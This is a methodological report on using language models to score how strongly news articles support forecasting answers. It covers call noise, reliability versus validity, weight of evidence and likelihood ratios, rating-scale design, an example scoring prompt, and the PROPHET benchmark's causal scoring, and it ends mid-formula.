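# Scoring how strongly a news article supports an answer with a language model, and how stable the scores are

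## The task and the terms it needs

An evidence score is a number a language model gives to rate how strongly one news article favours or opposes one answer to a question. Researchers use these scores to choose questions for forecasting benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing forecasting systems), to weigh the news behind a forecast, and to work out why a forecast went wrong. The scores are cheap to produce but unstable, because the same model often gives different scores when it rates the same article twice.

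Take the question "Will the central bank cut its rate in March?" and a short invented article:

> Employers added 12,000 jobs in January, the statistics office reported on Friday. Economists had expected 90,000. Unemployment rose from 4.3% to 4.6%, and the office lowered its job counts for November and December by a combined 40,000.

Central banks often cut rates when the labour market weakens, since cheaper borrowing encourages firms to spend and hire. A user puts the question and the article into a prompt and asks the model for a whole number from -5 (strongly favours no) through 0 (favours neither) to +5 (strongly favours yes). The model returns +3, but when the user sends the same prompt again, it returns +2.

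### Relevance, support, credibility and probability

The +3 is a rating of support, meaning which answer the article favours and how strongly. Relevance is whether an article bears on the question at all, whichever answer it favours. Four invented articles show how much support and relevance can differ.

| Article | Relevance (1 to 6) | Support for a cut (-5 to +5) | Credibility of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
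| Weak January jobs figures, from a news agency | 5 | +3 | High |
| Inflation jumps to 4.1%, from a news agency | 5 | -3 | High |
| A guide to how the bank's committee votes in March | 5 | 0 | High |
| The same weak jobs figures, from an anonymous account before the official release | 5 | +3, if true | Low |

A relevance rating gives all four articles the same 5, so it cannot distinguish a reason for a cut from a reason against one. It is still useful for removing the football results that a news search returns, but a high rating is only a reason to open the article.

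The last row concerns credibility, or how far a reader should trust the source. If true, the anonymous figures would favour a cut as much as the official ones. A model that returns a single number may discount for low credibility without showing it, so a +1 can stand for a weak fact from a good source or a strong fact from a bad one. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate strength from credibility in *LEAP*, a forecasting system in which a model rates each piece of evidence on its own and a formula combines the ratings. When the question asks for a quantity, such as a price, the model records the strength of the evidence, the tier of its source, its reliability and its match to the target in separate fields. Fixed code then turns these labels into a margin of uncertainty. A top-tier source multiplies the margin by 0.80 and a third-tier source by 1.15, so a poor source widens the range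 around the reported value without changing the value.

The table has no column for the probability of the answer because that probability depends on everything known about the question, not just one article. Suppose traders gave a March cut a 10% chance before the jobs report and a 25% chance after it. The report is clear evidence for yes, even though the answer is still probably no. When users ask a model "how likely is a cut, given this article?", its response reflects both the article and its prior assumptions about the bank.

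*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gives a reason not to calculate support by asking for the probability before and after the article and subtracting. The paper compares this method with asking directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The difference between two noisy estimates is unreliable, and the models were substantially better at judging the direction of a change than at stating well-calibrated probabilities.

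An article can also favour the answer that turns out wrong. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded search results while questions were still open and later replayed them to language models. One question was whether Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, would raise its rate in September 2026. The four models kept notes from one date to the next and emphasised softer inflation in them. All four models' forecasts drifted down while the market's went up, and the bank raised its rate. Softer inflation on its own counts against a rise, so a negative score for an article reporting it would have been fair. Tao, Li and Fan attribute the error to the notes, through which the models kept the same interpretation as other evidence came in.

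### Calls, sampling and temperature

A call is one request to the model with one prompt, and it returns one score. Identical calls can return different scores because the model's replies are generated partly at random. The model builds its reply one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each position, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. If the model gives 60% to +3, 30% to +2 and 10% to +4 at the point where the score belongs, about six calls in ten will return +3. If the prompt has the model reason before it answers, sampling also affects the reasoning. For example, one call discusses the downward revisions at length and another leaves them out, which changes the probabilities for the score.

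Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the software squares them before rescaling, so the 60%, 30% and 10% become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, and at T = 0 the software picks that token.

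Temperature can greatly affect how much repeated scores vary. In a test reported in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a model scored 30 replies five times each at three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores (roughly, their typical distance from their average) was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The average scores still ranked the replies about equally well, correlating at about 0.88 with the known levels at all three temperatures.

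A temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often a model's verdict flipped on repeated trials. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one of the 29 questions, GPT-4.1-mini still flipped half the time at temperature 0. The likely cause is the hosting service, because providers process many requests together and small rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) also cites mixture-of-experts routing, in which a model passes each token through only some of its internal sub-networks.

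Temperature seemed not to matter for one task in that physics study, in which a language model marked structured questions without a model solution. Its average error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. But an average over 1,151 items can stay nearly the same while individual marks change, and the individual mark is what matters to someone scoring a single article about jobs. In this report, call noise means variation between calls with an identical prompt and settings.

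### Reliability, bias and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under stated conditions. A model that scores the jobs article +3 on each of twenty calls is perfectly reliable under those conditions, but it may still be wrong. If careful economists would have settled on +1, the model has a bias, an error in a consistent direction, and the average of a thousand calls will still be two points too high.

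Validity is how well the score measures the support that its users take it to measure. Suppose the model scores articles by how gloomy they are. The gloomy jobs article gets +3, which looks right. The article about rising inflation is also gloomy, so it gets +3 too, although it favours no. Looking at the jobs article alone, however many times, would not reveal the problem.

Language models that grade other texts, usually called LLM judges, can also be consistent without being accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited twelve of them on student essays. On a common index of dependability that runs from 0 to 1, nine reached 0.80 with a single call and the other three needed two. But each judge had its own tendency to mark too high or too low, and lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 shifted the average mark by no more than 9 points in 1,000 for any of the eleven judges tested. The paper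 concludes that replication "sharpens a biased estimate". The reference marks were pooled scores that contained errors, so the exact size of each bias is uncertain, but the stability across temperatures does not depend on those marks.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges that had a severe position bias even though their agreement with themselves exceeded 0.95. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge that always picked the first answer would have this bias and still get a perfect reliability score.

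Sometimes a model's scores are wrong because it was asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines a study of AI agents working in teams. The study meant to count false assertions, but its judge looked for any statement incompatible with the facts, so it counted an agent's report of a teammate's mistake as the agent's own false assertion. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored them in the original way. Such reports were more common in one arm of the comparison than in the other, so the error biased the result instead of just adding noise. The equivalent mistake with news would be to ask the model how relevant an article is to an answer and treat its reply as a measure of support.

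### The Brier score and expected calibration error

Researchers usually check the forecasts made from evidence scores rather than the scores themselves, because a score of +3 is not a probability and can't be compared directly with what the bank did in March. They commonly use two measures.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 for a cut scores (0.7 - 1)² = 0.09 if the bank cuts and (0.7 - 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25, so 0.25 is the usual mark of no skill. Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of resolved questions for testing and training forecasting agents, instead adds up the squared errors over all possible answers, so the same 0.7 forecast scores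 0.18 if the bank cuts, and the worst possible score is 2.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and how often forecasts are right. To compute it, one sorts forecasts into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the forecasts. If six of ten forecasts at 80% confidence are right, and five of ten at 60%, then ECE = ½ × |0.80 - 0.60| + ½ × |0.60 - 0.50| = 0.15.

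A forecaster can get a low ECE without distinguishing questions that end in yes from those that end in no. Answering 50% to every question, when half the answers turn out to be yes, gives an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. *ForecastGym* reports a milder case, in which the average forecast of four models was as well calibrated as the market's but only about half as good at giving different probabilities to questions that ended differently.

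### Who uses evidence scores

Benchmark builders use such scores to discard questions that the available news cannot help anyone answer. In *PROPHET*, Tao, Bai and colleagues (2025) first rated articles for relevance and dropped those with the lowest rating as off topic and those with the highest because they gave the answer away. They then estimated how far each remaining article supported the correct answer, using a measure called Causal Intervened Likelihood. In *Forecast-Dojo*, a model judged a bundle of up to 15 articles per event as sufficient, partial or insufficient, and Ye and colleagues kept only the events with sufficient bundles. Together with a check for leaked outcomes, this step cut the evaluation set from 378 events to 230, so unstable verdicts would change which events the benchmark contains.

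To find where forecasts went wrong, *ForecastGym* used a model that knew the outcome to label the evidence available at each date as pointing toward that outcome, against it or both ways, and to rate how strongly. GPT-5.6 Terra kept up with the market where the evidence pointed toward the outcome, with a Brier score of 0.133 against the market's 0.137. It fell behind where the evidence was mixed (0.266 against 0.222) or pointed the other way (0.387 against 0.313). Knowing the outcome may have biased the labels on ambiguous evidence, which is one reason to treat the split as a diagnosis and not as a measurement of the forecasters.

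The remaining use, weighing evidence while making a forecast, began with rating articles for relevance. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that searched for news, filtered it, summarised it and produced a probability. To filter the news, GPT-3.5-Turbo at temperature 0 rated each article from 1 (irrelevant) to 6 (most relevant), and the system discarded articles rated 3 or below. The prompt had no question about which answer the article favoured. The system gave the model only each article's title and first 250 words, which saved about 70% of the cost.

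The team tested this shortcut on 169 articles from 15 questions, taking GPT-4's ratings of the full texts as correct. The filter kept 73% of the articles that GPT-4 rated relevant, and 65% of the articles it kept had that rating. These figures measure how well a cheap model's ratings of an article's opening agree with a better model's ratings of the full text. They don't show whether either model's ratings would match a human forecaster's. The team did not tune the threshold or the wording.

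In that system, direction came in later, when the forecasting model read the summaries, listed reasons for yes and for no, and rated the strength of each reason. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) still used a prompt of this kind. With such a prompt, the model rates arguments it has composed from many articles, so there is no separate score for the jobs report.

Later systems score direction and strength more directly. In Cao, Du and colleagues' *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), the model gives each factor a multiplier on the odds, above 1 if it favours yes and below 1 if it favours no. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) has the model judge how typical the evidence would be, first if the answer were yes and then if it were no, and forms a likelihood ratio from the two judgements. *B-CARE* (2026) deals with an author's stance toward a target, not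 with forecasts. It scores the evidence for "in favour", "against" and "neither" separately, each from 0 (no supporting evidence) to 3 (strong and direct evidence).

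## Deciding what the score means and how to ask for it

The odds multipliers, likelihood ratios and 0-to-3 ratings in these systems measure different quantities, though people would describe any of them as how strongly an article supports an answer. Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about which quantity best fits that description. The candidates differ mainly in how much they depend on what the reader believed before reading the article. This dependence determines whether scores from different questions are comparable and whether it makes sense to add them.

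H is the answer under test, here "yes, the bank will cut in March", and E is what the article reports, a jobs report about as weak as January's. P(H) is the probability of H before the article, called the prior, and P(H|E) is its probability afterwards, called the posterior. P(E|H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true. Suppose the prior is 0.30, and a report this weak comes out 60% of the time when the bank is about to cut and 20% of the time when it is not.

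### Weight of evidence

The likelihood ratio is P(E|H) divided by P(E|not H), which for the jobs report is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Seeing the report multiplies the odds of a cut by 3. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1-p), so a prior of 0.30 means odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 1.29, or a probability of 0.56.

I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence* (1985), defined the weight of evidence as the logarithm of this ratio. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War, and one of the codebreakers' names for the quantity was simply "score". He derived the definition from what a weight ought to do. It should depend only on how probable the evidence is if H is true and how probable it is if H is false, and the posterior should depend only on the weight and the prior. By Bayes's theorem, both conditions can hold only if the weight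 rises with the likelihood ratio and depends on nothing else. That still leaves a choice between the ratio, its square, its logarithm and so on. Good took the logarithm because he wanted weights to add, like weights in the pan of a balance:

log-odds after the article = log-odds before it + weight of evidence

With logarithms to base 10, the jobs report weighs log 3 = 0.48. Turing called the unit on this scale a ban and a tenth of it a deciban, so the report weighs 4.8 decibans. An independent article equally strong on the other side would weigh -4.8 decibans and cancel it.

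The main advantage of the likelihood ratio for scoring articles one at a time is that it does not depend on the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation gives a theorem to this effect. Suppose two articles are independent in the sense that, whether H is true or false, seeing one does not change the probability of the other. One might reasonably require that the first article support H equally whether or not the reader has seen the second. Under two mild background conditions, only the likelihood ratio and quantities that rise and fall with it meet this requirement.

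Likelihoods may also be easier to judge than posteriors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* describes them as typically easier to ascertain and less subjective. Past jobs reports and rate decisions bear directly on the 0.6 and the 0.2, while the posterior also requires a view on everything else that might move the bank. Good was more cautious about judging each likelihood separately. In legal cases the probability of the full evidence is minute under either hypothesis, often below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and he thought people would find the ratio easier to judge than the two probabilities. News poses the same difficulty, since the chance that a reporter writes exactly these sentences is close to zero whatever the bank does. So a prompt should describe a class of events, such as a jobs report this far below expectations, and ask how its probability compares in the two cases.

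The ratio still depends partly on prior beliefs, because "no" covers both holding the rate and raising it. Say the weak report has a 24% chance of appearing before a hold and a 4% chance before a rise. If holds make up four fifths of the probability of "no", then P(E|no) = 0.8 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.20 and the ratio is 3. A reader who thinks a rise is as likely as a hold gets P(E|no) = 0.14 and a ratio of 4.3. One number is not enough when a question has more than two answers. In *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025) replace the single log ratio with a vector, which would contain two numbers for the three outcomes cut, hold and raise.

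Noé and colleagues also define calibration for log ratios. If a model is calibrated, an article to which it gives a ratio of 3 is three times as likely to turn up on a question that ends in yes as on one that ends in no. Users can check this against outcomes, which they can't do with "strongly supports".

### The rise in probability and the contrast

The rise in probability, P(H|E) - P(H), is closer to what people mean when they ask how much an article changed the outlook. The jobs report lifts the probability of a cut from 0.30 to 0.56, a rise of 0.26. If the probability had already been 0.90, the same report would have lifted it to 0.96, a rise of 0.06. The likelihood ratio is 3 in both cases, as it was for the traders who moved from 10% to 25%.

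Good objected to the rise in probability because it treats a move from 1/2 to 3/4 as equal to a move from 3/4 to 1, even though the second takes the reader all the way to certainty. A likelihood ratio of 3 is enough to produce the first move, but no finite ratio can produce the second.

The rise has the advantage that it can be added across answers. If an article raises the probability of a quarter-point cut by 0.20 and of a half-point cut by 0.06, it raises the probability of either by 0.26, and the probability of no cut falls by the same amount. Likelihood ratios can't be added this way. The rise is therefore probably the better score for explaining to readers why a published forecast moved.

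The contrast, P(H|E) - P(H|not E), is the probability of H if the weak report appears minus its probability if it does not. The probability of a cut is 0.56 with the weak report and would be 0.18 without it, so the contrast is 0.39, calculated from the unrounded probabilities. It always equals the rise divided by the probability of not seeing E.

| Prior | Posterior | Likelihood ratio | Weight (decibans) | Rise | Contrast |
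|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 3 | 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 3 | 4.8 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 3 | 4.8 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Christensen (1999) applied the contrast to evidence that people already have. Suppose a leak has made everyone 99% sure that the jobs figures will be weak. The official report then raises the probability of a cut by just 0.004, with a likelihood ratio of 1.02, because the leak has already caused nearly all of the change. The contrast is still 0.39. This difference matters in practice because news often repeats what its readers know. The contrast suits a user who wants to know how much the probability of a cut depends on the jobs figures, but not one who wants to know how much today's article adds.

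The contrast gives a discovery and its opposite scores of equal size, even when one is far more informative than the other. *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support* (Eells and Fitelson, 2002) shows this with a card drawn at random from a deck. Learning that the card is the seven of spades proves that it is black, while learning that it is not the seven of spades reveals almost nothing about its colour. Yet the contrast is +0.51 for the first discovery and -0.51 for the second. The rise is +0.50 and -0.01, and the log likelihood ratio separates them even more sharply. News has many such cases. A committee member's public promise to vote for a cut would be strong evidence for one, but a day without such a promise is hardly evidence against one. *A Problem For the Alternative Difference Measure of Confirmation* (Climenhaga, 2013) also concludes from a series of examples that the contrast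 should not serve as a measure of confirmation.

Even for two articles on the same question, the contrast can give a different ranking from the other measures. Suppose a committee member hints at a cut, and such hints occur 4% of the time before a cut and 1% of the time otherwise. The hint has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability of a cut by 0.33 from the prior of 0.30, so it scores higher than the jobs report on both measures. Its contrast is 0.34, below the report's 0.39, because hints are rare and the absence of one barely changes the probability of a cut. The score in the PROPHET benchmark is also a contrast, but it compares making the event happen with preventing it.

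Eells and Fitelson compared five measures and found that only the rise and the log likelihood ratio passed all their tests. Researchers still disagree about which of the two is better. Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021), in *The Bayes' factor*, defend the likelihood ratio as the best measure for courts, while Roche, in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination*, questions one philosopher's case for preferring it. Others cited in the encyclopedia's entry on confirmation hold that different measures capture "distinct, complementary notions of evidential support".

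Even a user who accepts that view must pick one measure for each job. For ranking articles on a single question with a fixed prior, either the rise or the likelihood ratio will do, because both give the same order. The choice matters when comparing scores across questions, or when earlier articles have already moved the forecast. The weight of evidence is better for those jobs because an article keeps the same weight regardless of the prior, and the weights of independent articles add.

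### What an ordinary prompt leaves open

The prompt "How strongly does this article support yes, from -5 to +5?" is ambiguous about which of these quantities the model should report. With a prior of 0.30, the score could be based on a ratio of 3, a rise of 0.26, a contrast of 0.39 or the posterior of 0.56. With a prior of 0.90, a score based on the ratio might be +3 and one based on the rise might be +1, and both would be consistent with a correct reading of the article. If the quantity the model reports varies between calls, the scores vary too, and the user will see this as noise.

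The measures can change in opposite directions as the prior increases. The encyclopedia's entry describes another measure, the rise in probability divided by the largest rise possible. For the jobs report, this share increases from 0.38 at a prior of 0.30 to 0.64 at a prior of 0.90, while the ordinary rise gets smaller.

Something similar happens with published ratings. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rate false claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), first on their own and then with fabricated evidence. GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.19 to 2.86 for the most blatant falsehoods and from 1.94 to 3.91 for subtle distortions. Which claims the evidence helped more depends on how the change is measured, since the subtle claims gained more points (1.97 against 1.67) but the blatant ones gained more as a percentage of their starting rating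 (140% against 102%).

### One signed scale or two

The weight of evidence for a yes-or-no question fits well on a single scale, with plus for yes and minus for no. Swapping H with its negation inverts the likelihood ratio and changes the sign of its logarithm, so 4.8 decibans for a cut are exactly 4.8 against no cut. Eells and Fitelson call this property hypothesis symmetry and find it appealing because any belief one answer gains must come from the other, though they admit they have no conclusive argument for it. The rise and the contrast also have this property, but the ratio of posterior to prior, P(H|E)/P(H), does not. The jobs report multiplies the probability of a cut by 1.88 and that of no cut by 0.63, and these factors are not reciprocals.

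A signed score hides conflict within an article. If one story reports both the weak jobs figures and a jump in inflation, the two may cancel to a score of 0, the same as for the guide to how the committee votes. Separate ratings for and against would be 3 and 3 for the first article and 0 and 0 for the second. Someone auditing a forecast may need to know that an article held strong evidence on each side. But separate ratings give the model a second number to get wrong, and the user still needs a rule for turning the pair into a net weight. A simpler option is to have the model name the strongest point on each side in words and then give a single net score. With three or more answers, a signed scale no longer works, and the model has to judge the evidence under each outcome separately.

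### Labels, points and anchors

A language model can easily use verbal labels such as "weak" and "strong", but "strong" might mean twice as likely in one call and ten times as likely in the next. A number alone has the same problem, though it looks more precise. An anchor, which is a description attached to a point on the scale, can define what a label or number means. Without anchors, the model might give +5 to any clearly favourable article, leaving no higher score for stronger evidence such as a leaked draft of the bank's announcement.

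The range of the scale can also affect the ratings. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0-5, 0-10 and 0-100. The items came from six benchmarks covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chat replies. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so only the range changed. They measured agreement between the average human scores and the average model scores with an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when the scores are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one group consistently marks higher. The intraclass correlation was 0.853 on the 0-5 scale, 0.840 on 0-100 and 0.805 on 0-10.

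The gap between 0-5 and 0-100 is small for a sample of 150 items, and the best scale depended on the task. Sentence similarity did best on 0-100 (0.928 against 0.905 on 0-5), and chat replies did best on 0-10 (0.570 against 0.517). None of the tasks involved news or negative scores, so the result only weakly favors a short scale for scoring evidence.

Li and colleagues also rescaled the scores to a common range and measured how well each model's scores agreed across the three scales. Agreement averaged about 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 for chat replies, and for the smallest model, Mistral-7B, it was 0.48 on chat replies. Changing the scale mid-project can therefore change the judgements as well as the range of the scores, so a threshold tuned on a 0-10 scale may not work on a 0-5 scale if it is simply halved.

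Prompt wording interacts with the choice of points on the scale. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) describes an experiment with 58 wordings of a request to rate the quality of 2,780 journal articles from 1 to 4. The researchers gave each wording to the model Gemma 3 ten times per article and compared the average score with one expert's rating. Most prompts that asked for whole numbers produced almost only 3s. In one run, the model gave 2,643 articles a 3, 102 a 2 and 35 a 4. It never gave a 1 in more than 1.6 million requests.

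Inviting the model to give "a value between" the whole numbers spread its scores over 14 to 18 values. The correlation with the expert's ranking rose from 0.35 to 0.38, while the chance that a repeated call would return a different score rose from 3% to 29%. The most stable wordings, whose scores changed on about 1% of repeats, had the lowest correlations with the expert, between 0.17 and 0.23. A coarse scale can look reliable just because the model keeps choosing the same point, so stability alone is not a good reason to choose a scale.

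These lessons do not carry over reliably between models. The wordings that worked best for Gemma 3 tended to work worst for GPT-4.1-mini, and the two models' results had a correlation of -0.68 across the 58 prompts. Fractions also made GPT-4.1-mini perform worse. Gemma 3 tended not to give low scores, and asking for the lowest plausible score to correct this lowered its scores but also made them match the expert's less closely. Users with trusted ratings for a set of articles should test a few scales on their own model. If the service provides token probabilities, users can also recover some of the detail that a coarse scale loses from those.

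Good's work suggests how to space the anchors. He thought a deciban, a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest difference in evidence that people can perceive. His colleagues at Bletchley Park were recording weights to a tenth of a deciban, and he proposed the half-deciban as the unit instead, which saved much writing with little loss of accuracy.

If each point on a -5 to +5 scale stands for two decibans, the points from +1 to +5 correspond to ratios of about 1.6, 2.5, 4, 6 and 10. Within that range, rounding to a whole point changes the weight of evidence by at most one deciban. Because the steps are equal in decibans, averaging the scores also averages the weights of evidence. The jobs report, at 4.8 decibans, falls at 2.4 on this scale, so a model that sometimes answers +2 and sometimes +3 could be right on average. The user has to check against outcomes whether a model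 uses the points as described. Direct requests for a log ratio have tended to fail, which is a reason to offer described points instead.

### A neutral score and an irrelevant article

A score of 0 should mean that the article is equally probable under both answers. If the model has no separate way to record irrelevance, it will also return 0 for irrelevant articles, such as football results, and perhaps for articles it can't interpret. These zeros don't change a sum of weights, but they pull an average toward 0, so ten irrelevant articles at 0 and one good article at +3 average 0.27.

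The fix is to ask about relevance in a separate field and have the model write "none" instead of a score when the article has no bearing on the question. An article with opposing facts of equal strength still gets a 0, and so does the guide to the committee's voting procedure.

### What the model sees

Whether to show the model a prior depends on which quantity the user wants. The rise in probability can't be calculated without a prior, so the user must supply one or accept whatever the model assumes. The weight of evidence needs no prior for H, and showing one is risky because a model that reads that traders put the chance of a cut at 90% may report how likely a cut is instead of how strongly the article supports one, or give a low score because the probability has little room left to rise. The model does need background that affects how surprising the article is, such as economists' earlier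 forecasts and the date of the next meeting. Good's definition includes such background as a condition on both likelihoods.

Other articles are a harder case. *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) gives the general rule that the weight of two pieces of evidence together is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first. If a second article only repeats the January figures, its weight given the first is zero, because a reader who knows the figures learns nothing from seeing them again. If it were scored alone, it would get +2 or +3, and adding that to the first article's score would count the same news twice.

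In theory, showing the model the earlier articles is the correct way to get that conditional weight. In practice, it makes each score depend on the reading order and lets a mistaken interpretation persist, as it did in the notes behind ForecastGym's Norges Bank forecasts. Scoring each article alone gives numbers that others can reproduce and reuse, but someone has to remove the duplicates separately. For a general-purpose evidence score, scoring each article alone seems better.

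The prompt should normally leave out the true answer. If the prompt says that the bank did cut, the model can find support for a cut in almost any article, and its scores would not show what a forecaster could have concluded at the time. Auditors who reveal the answer to explain a known failure, as in ForecastGym, should keep those scores separate from scores made without it. Even when the prompt leaves the answer out, the model may have learned it in training if the event predates the end of the training data. Telling the model to ignore later events may help, but there is no guarantee that it can do so.

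### Reasoning and the form of the reply

Reasoning can influence the score only if the model writes it first, and an explanation written afterwards may only justify a number already given. This favours asking for the reasoning first, particularly when the model must weigh facts on both sides. However, reasoning uses more tokens and can add to call noise. Keeping it to a few sentences on a fixed subject should limit both problems. Li and colleagues got their scale-length results from models that gave only a number, with their reasoning mode off, so the results may not hold for prompts that ask for reasoning first.

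The user's software also has to find the score in the reply. In the experiment with 58 wordings, Gemma 3 sometimes began a written report although the prompt asked for no words. The software cut replies off after ten tokens, so articles that got such a reply received no score. Under the plainest wordings, between 161 and 1,931 of the 2,780 articles received usable scores. A prompt that asks for reasoning needs a generous length limit and a fixed last line for the score.

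### An example prompt

The prompt below has the model score the weight of evidence on the two-deciban scale. The user's software converts a score s into a likelihood ratio by computing 10 to the power s/5, so +3 becomes about 4 and an average of 2.5 becomes about 3.2. The prompt gives the model no prior, no other articles and no outcome, and it keeps relevance and credibility in separate fields.

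> Read one news article and judge how strongly it favours one answer to a question.
>
> **Question:** Will the central bank cut its policy rate at its March meeting? "Yes" means that it cuts the rate by any amount. "No" means that it holds or raises the rate.
>
> **Background before the article appeared:** The bank held its rate in January. Its next decision is on 18 March.
>
> **Article, published on 6 February:** Employers added 12,000 jobs in January, the statistics office reported on Friday. Economists had expected 90,000. Unemployment rose from 4.3% to 4.6%, and the office lowered its job counts for November and December by a combined 40,000.
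>
> **What to judge:** Imagine many situations that match this background. In some, the bank goes on to cut in March. In the others, it does not. Compare how often news like this would appear in the two groups. Judge the events in the article, not its exact wording or its tone. Do not estimate how likely a cut is. Assume that the article's factual claims are true, and ignore anything you know about events after 6 February.
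>
> **Reasoning:** In no more than four sentences, name the strongest point in the article for yes and the strongest point for no. If there is no point on one side, write that. Then compare the two groups.
>
> **Score:** Choose one whole number.
>
> - +5: at least 10 times as likely if the answer is yes
> - +4: about 6 times as likely if yes
> - +3: about 4 times as likely if yes
> - +2: about 2.5 times as likely if yes
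> - +1: about 1.6 times as likely if yes
> - 0: about equally likely either way
> - -1 to -5: the same steps, but more likely if the answer is no
>
> If the article has no bearing on the question, write "none" instead of a number. Use 0 only for an article that bears on the question but favours neither answer.
>
> **Credibility:** Rate the source as high, medium or low. Do not let this rating change the score.
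>
> After your reasoning, end with exactly these three lines, filled in:
>
> Relevant: yes or no
>
> Credibility: high, medium or low
>
> Score: a whole number from -5 to +5, or none

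## How the PROPHET benchmark scores each article

With the example prompt, a model rates the weight of one article directly, without being shown the outcome. For the PROPHET benchmark, Tao and colleagues instead calculated each article's score from many separate probability estimates, using the answer that had turned out to be right. They wanted to keep only the questions that the news made answerable.

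### The questions and their articles

The first version of the paper, from 2025, sorts 152 questions. A revision from January 2026 uses questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events. The revision includes the questions that resolved (had their answers settled) between 1 and 31 January 2025, except personal questions and those that attracted little interest.

For each question, a language model wrote three kinds of search query: for names and events in the question, for steps that would settle it, and for similar past events. The team ran the queries on MediaCloud, an open-source news archive, downloaded the articles and discarded any dated after the question resolved.

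The team then dropped the articles that a model had rated 1 or 6 out of 6 for relevance. They dropped the 6s as a precaution against wrong publication dates, which can make a report of the outcome look like earlier news. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows one such error, a search result dated 14 January 2024 that mentions a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. But PROPHET's prompt defines a 6 only as "most relevant" and doesn't mention outcomes, so a model could give a 6 to the jobs report and a 5 to a misdated article that mentions the bank's decision in passing. The filter probably removes some of the best legitimate evidence and still misses some leaks.

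### What CIL measures

Let X be the event in an article, with X = 1 if it happens and X = 0 if it does not. The paper defines Causal Intervened Likelihood (CIL) as

CIL = P(correct answer | do(X = 1)) - P(correct answer | do(X = 0))

The do-operator, written do(X = 1), means that someone forces X to happen, as opposed to seeing that it has happened. Tao and colleagues illustrate the difference with ice cream and drowning. Both increase in hot weather, so drownings are more likely on days when ice-cream sales are high, but forcing shops to sell more ice cream would not cause more drownings. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, forcing X means deleting every arrow that points into X, as *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (2025) explains. The usual causes of X then no longer affect whether it happens.

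The outcome affects only the sign of an article's CIL. Suppose that making the jobs report weak raises the probability of a cut by 0.17. The article's CIL is then +0.17 if the bank went on to cut and -0.17 if it did not. A forecaster could estimate the 0.17 in February but could not tell which articles had positive CIL until the bank had decided.

A wrong answer in the records therefore reverses every score for that question, so the strongest evidence against the actual outcome counts as the strongest evidence for it. In the revised paper, one illustration gives "yes" as the answer to whether the total value of cryptocurrencies would reach $4 trillion on 20 January 2025, and another gives "no", so one of them must be wrong.

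### From interventions to ordinary probabilities

The probabilities under do(X = 1) can't be measured by experiment, because nobody can rerun January with a different jobs report. Tao and colleagues argue that a language model can't supply them directly either, because it has learned from text about a world in which people mostly observe events. They therefore convert these probabilities into ordinary conditional ones, which requires two assumptions.

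The first is temporality, meaning that a later event cannot cause an earlier one. The second is a dependency window of w days, meaning that one event can directly influence another only if they are at most w days apart. Older events can have only an indirect influence, through events in between.

Under these assumptions, the direct causes of X all lie in the w days before it. The events reported in those days are its neighbours, and each possible pattern of neighbours happening or not happening is a case. The formula is

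P(answer | do(X = 1)) = sum over all cases of P(answer | X = 1, case) × P(case)

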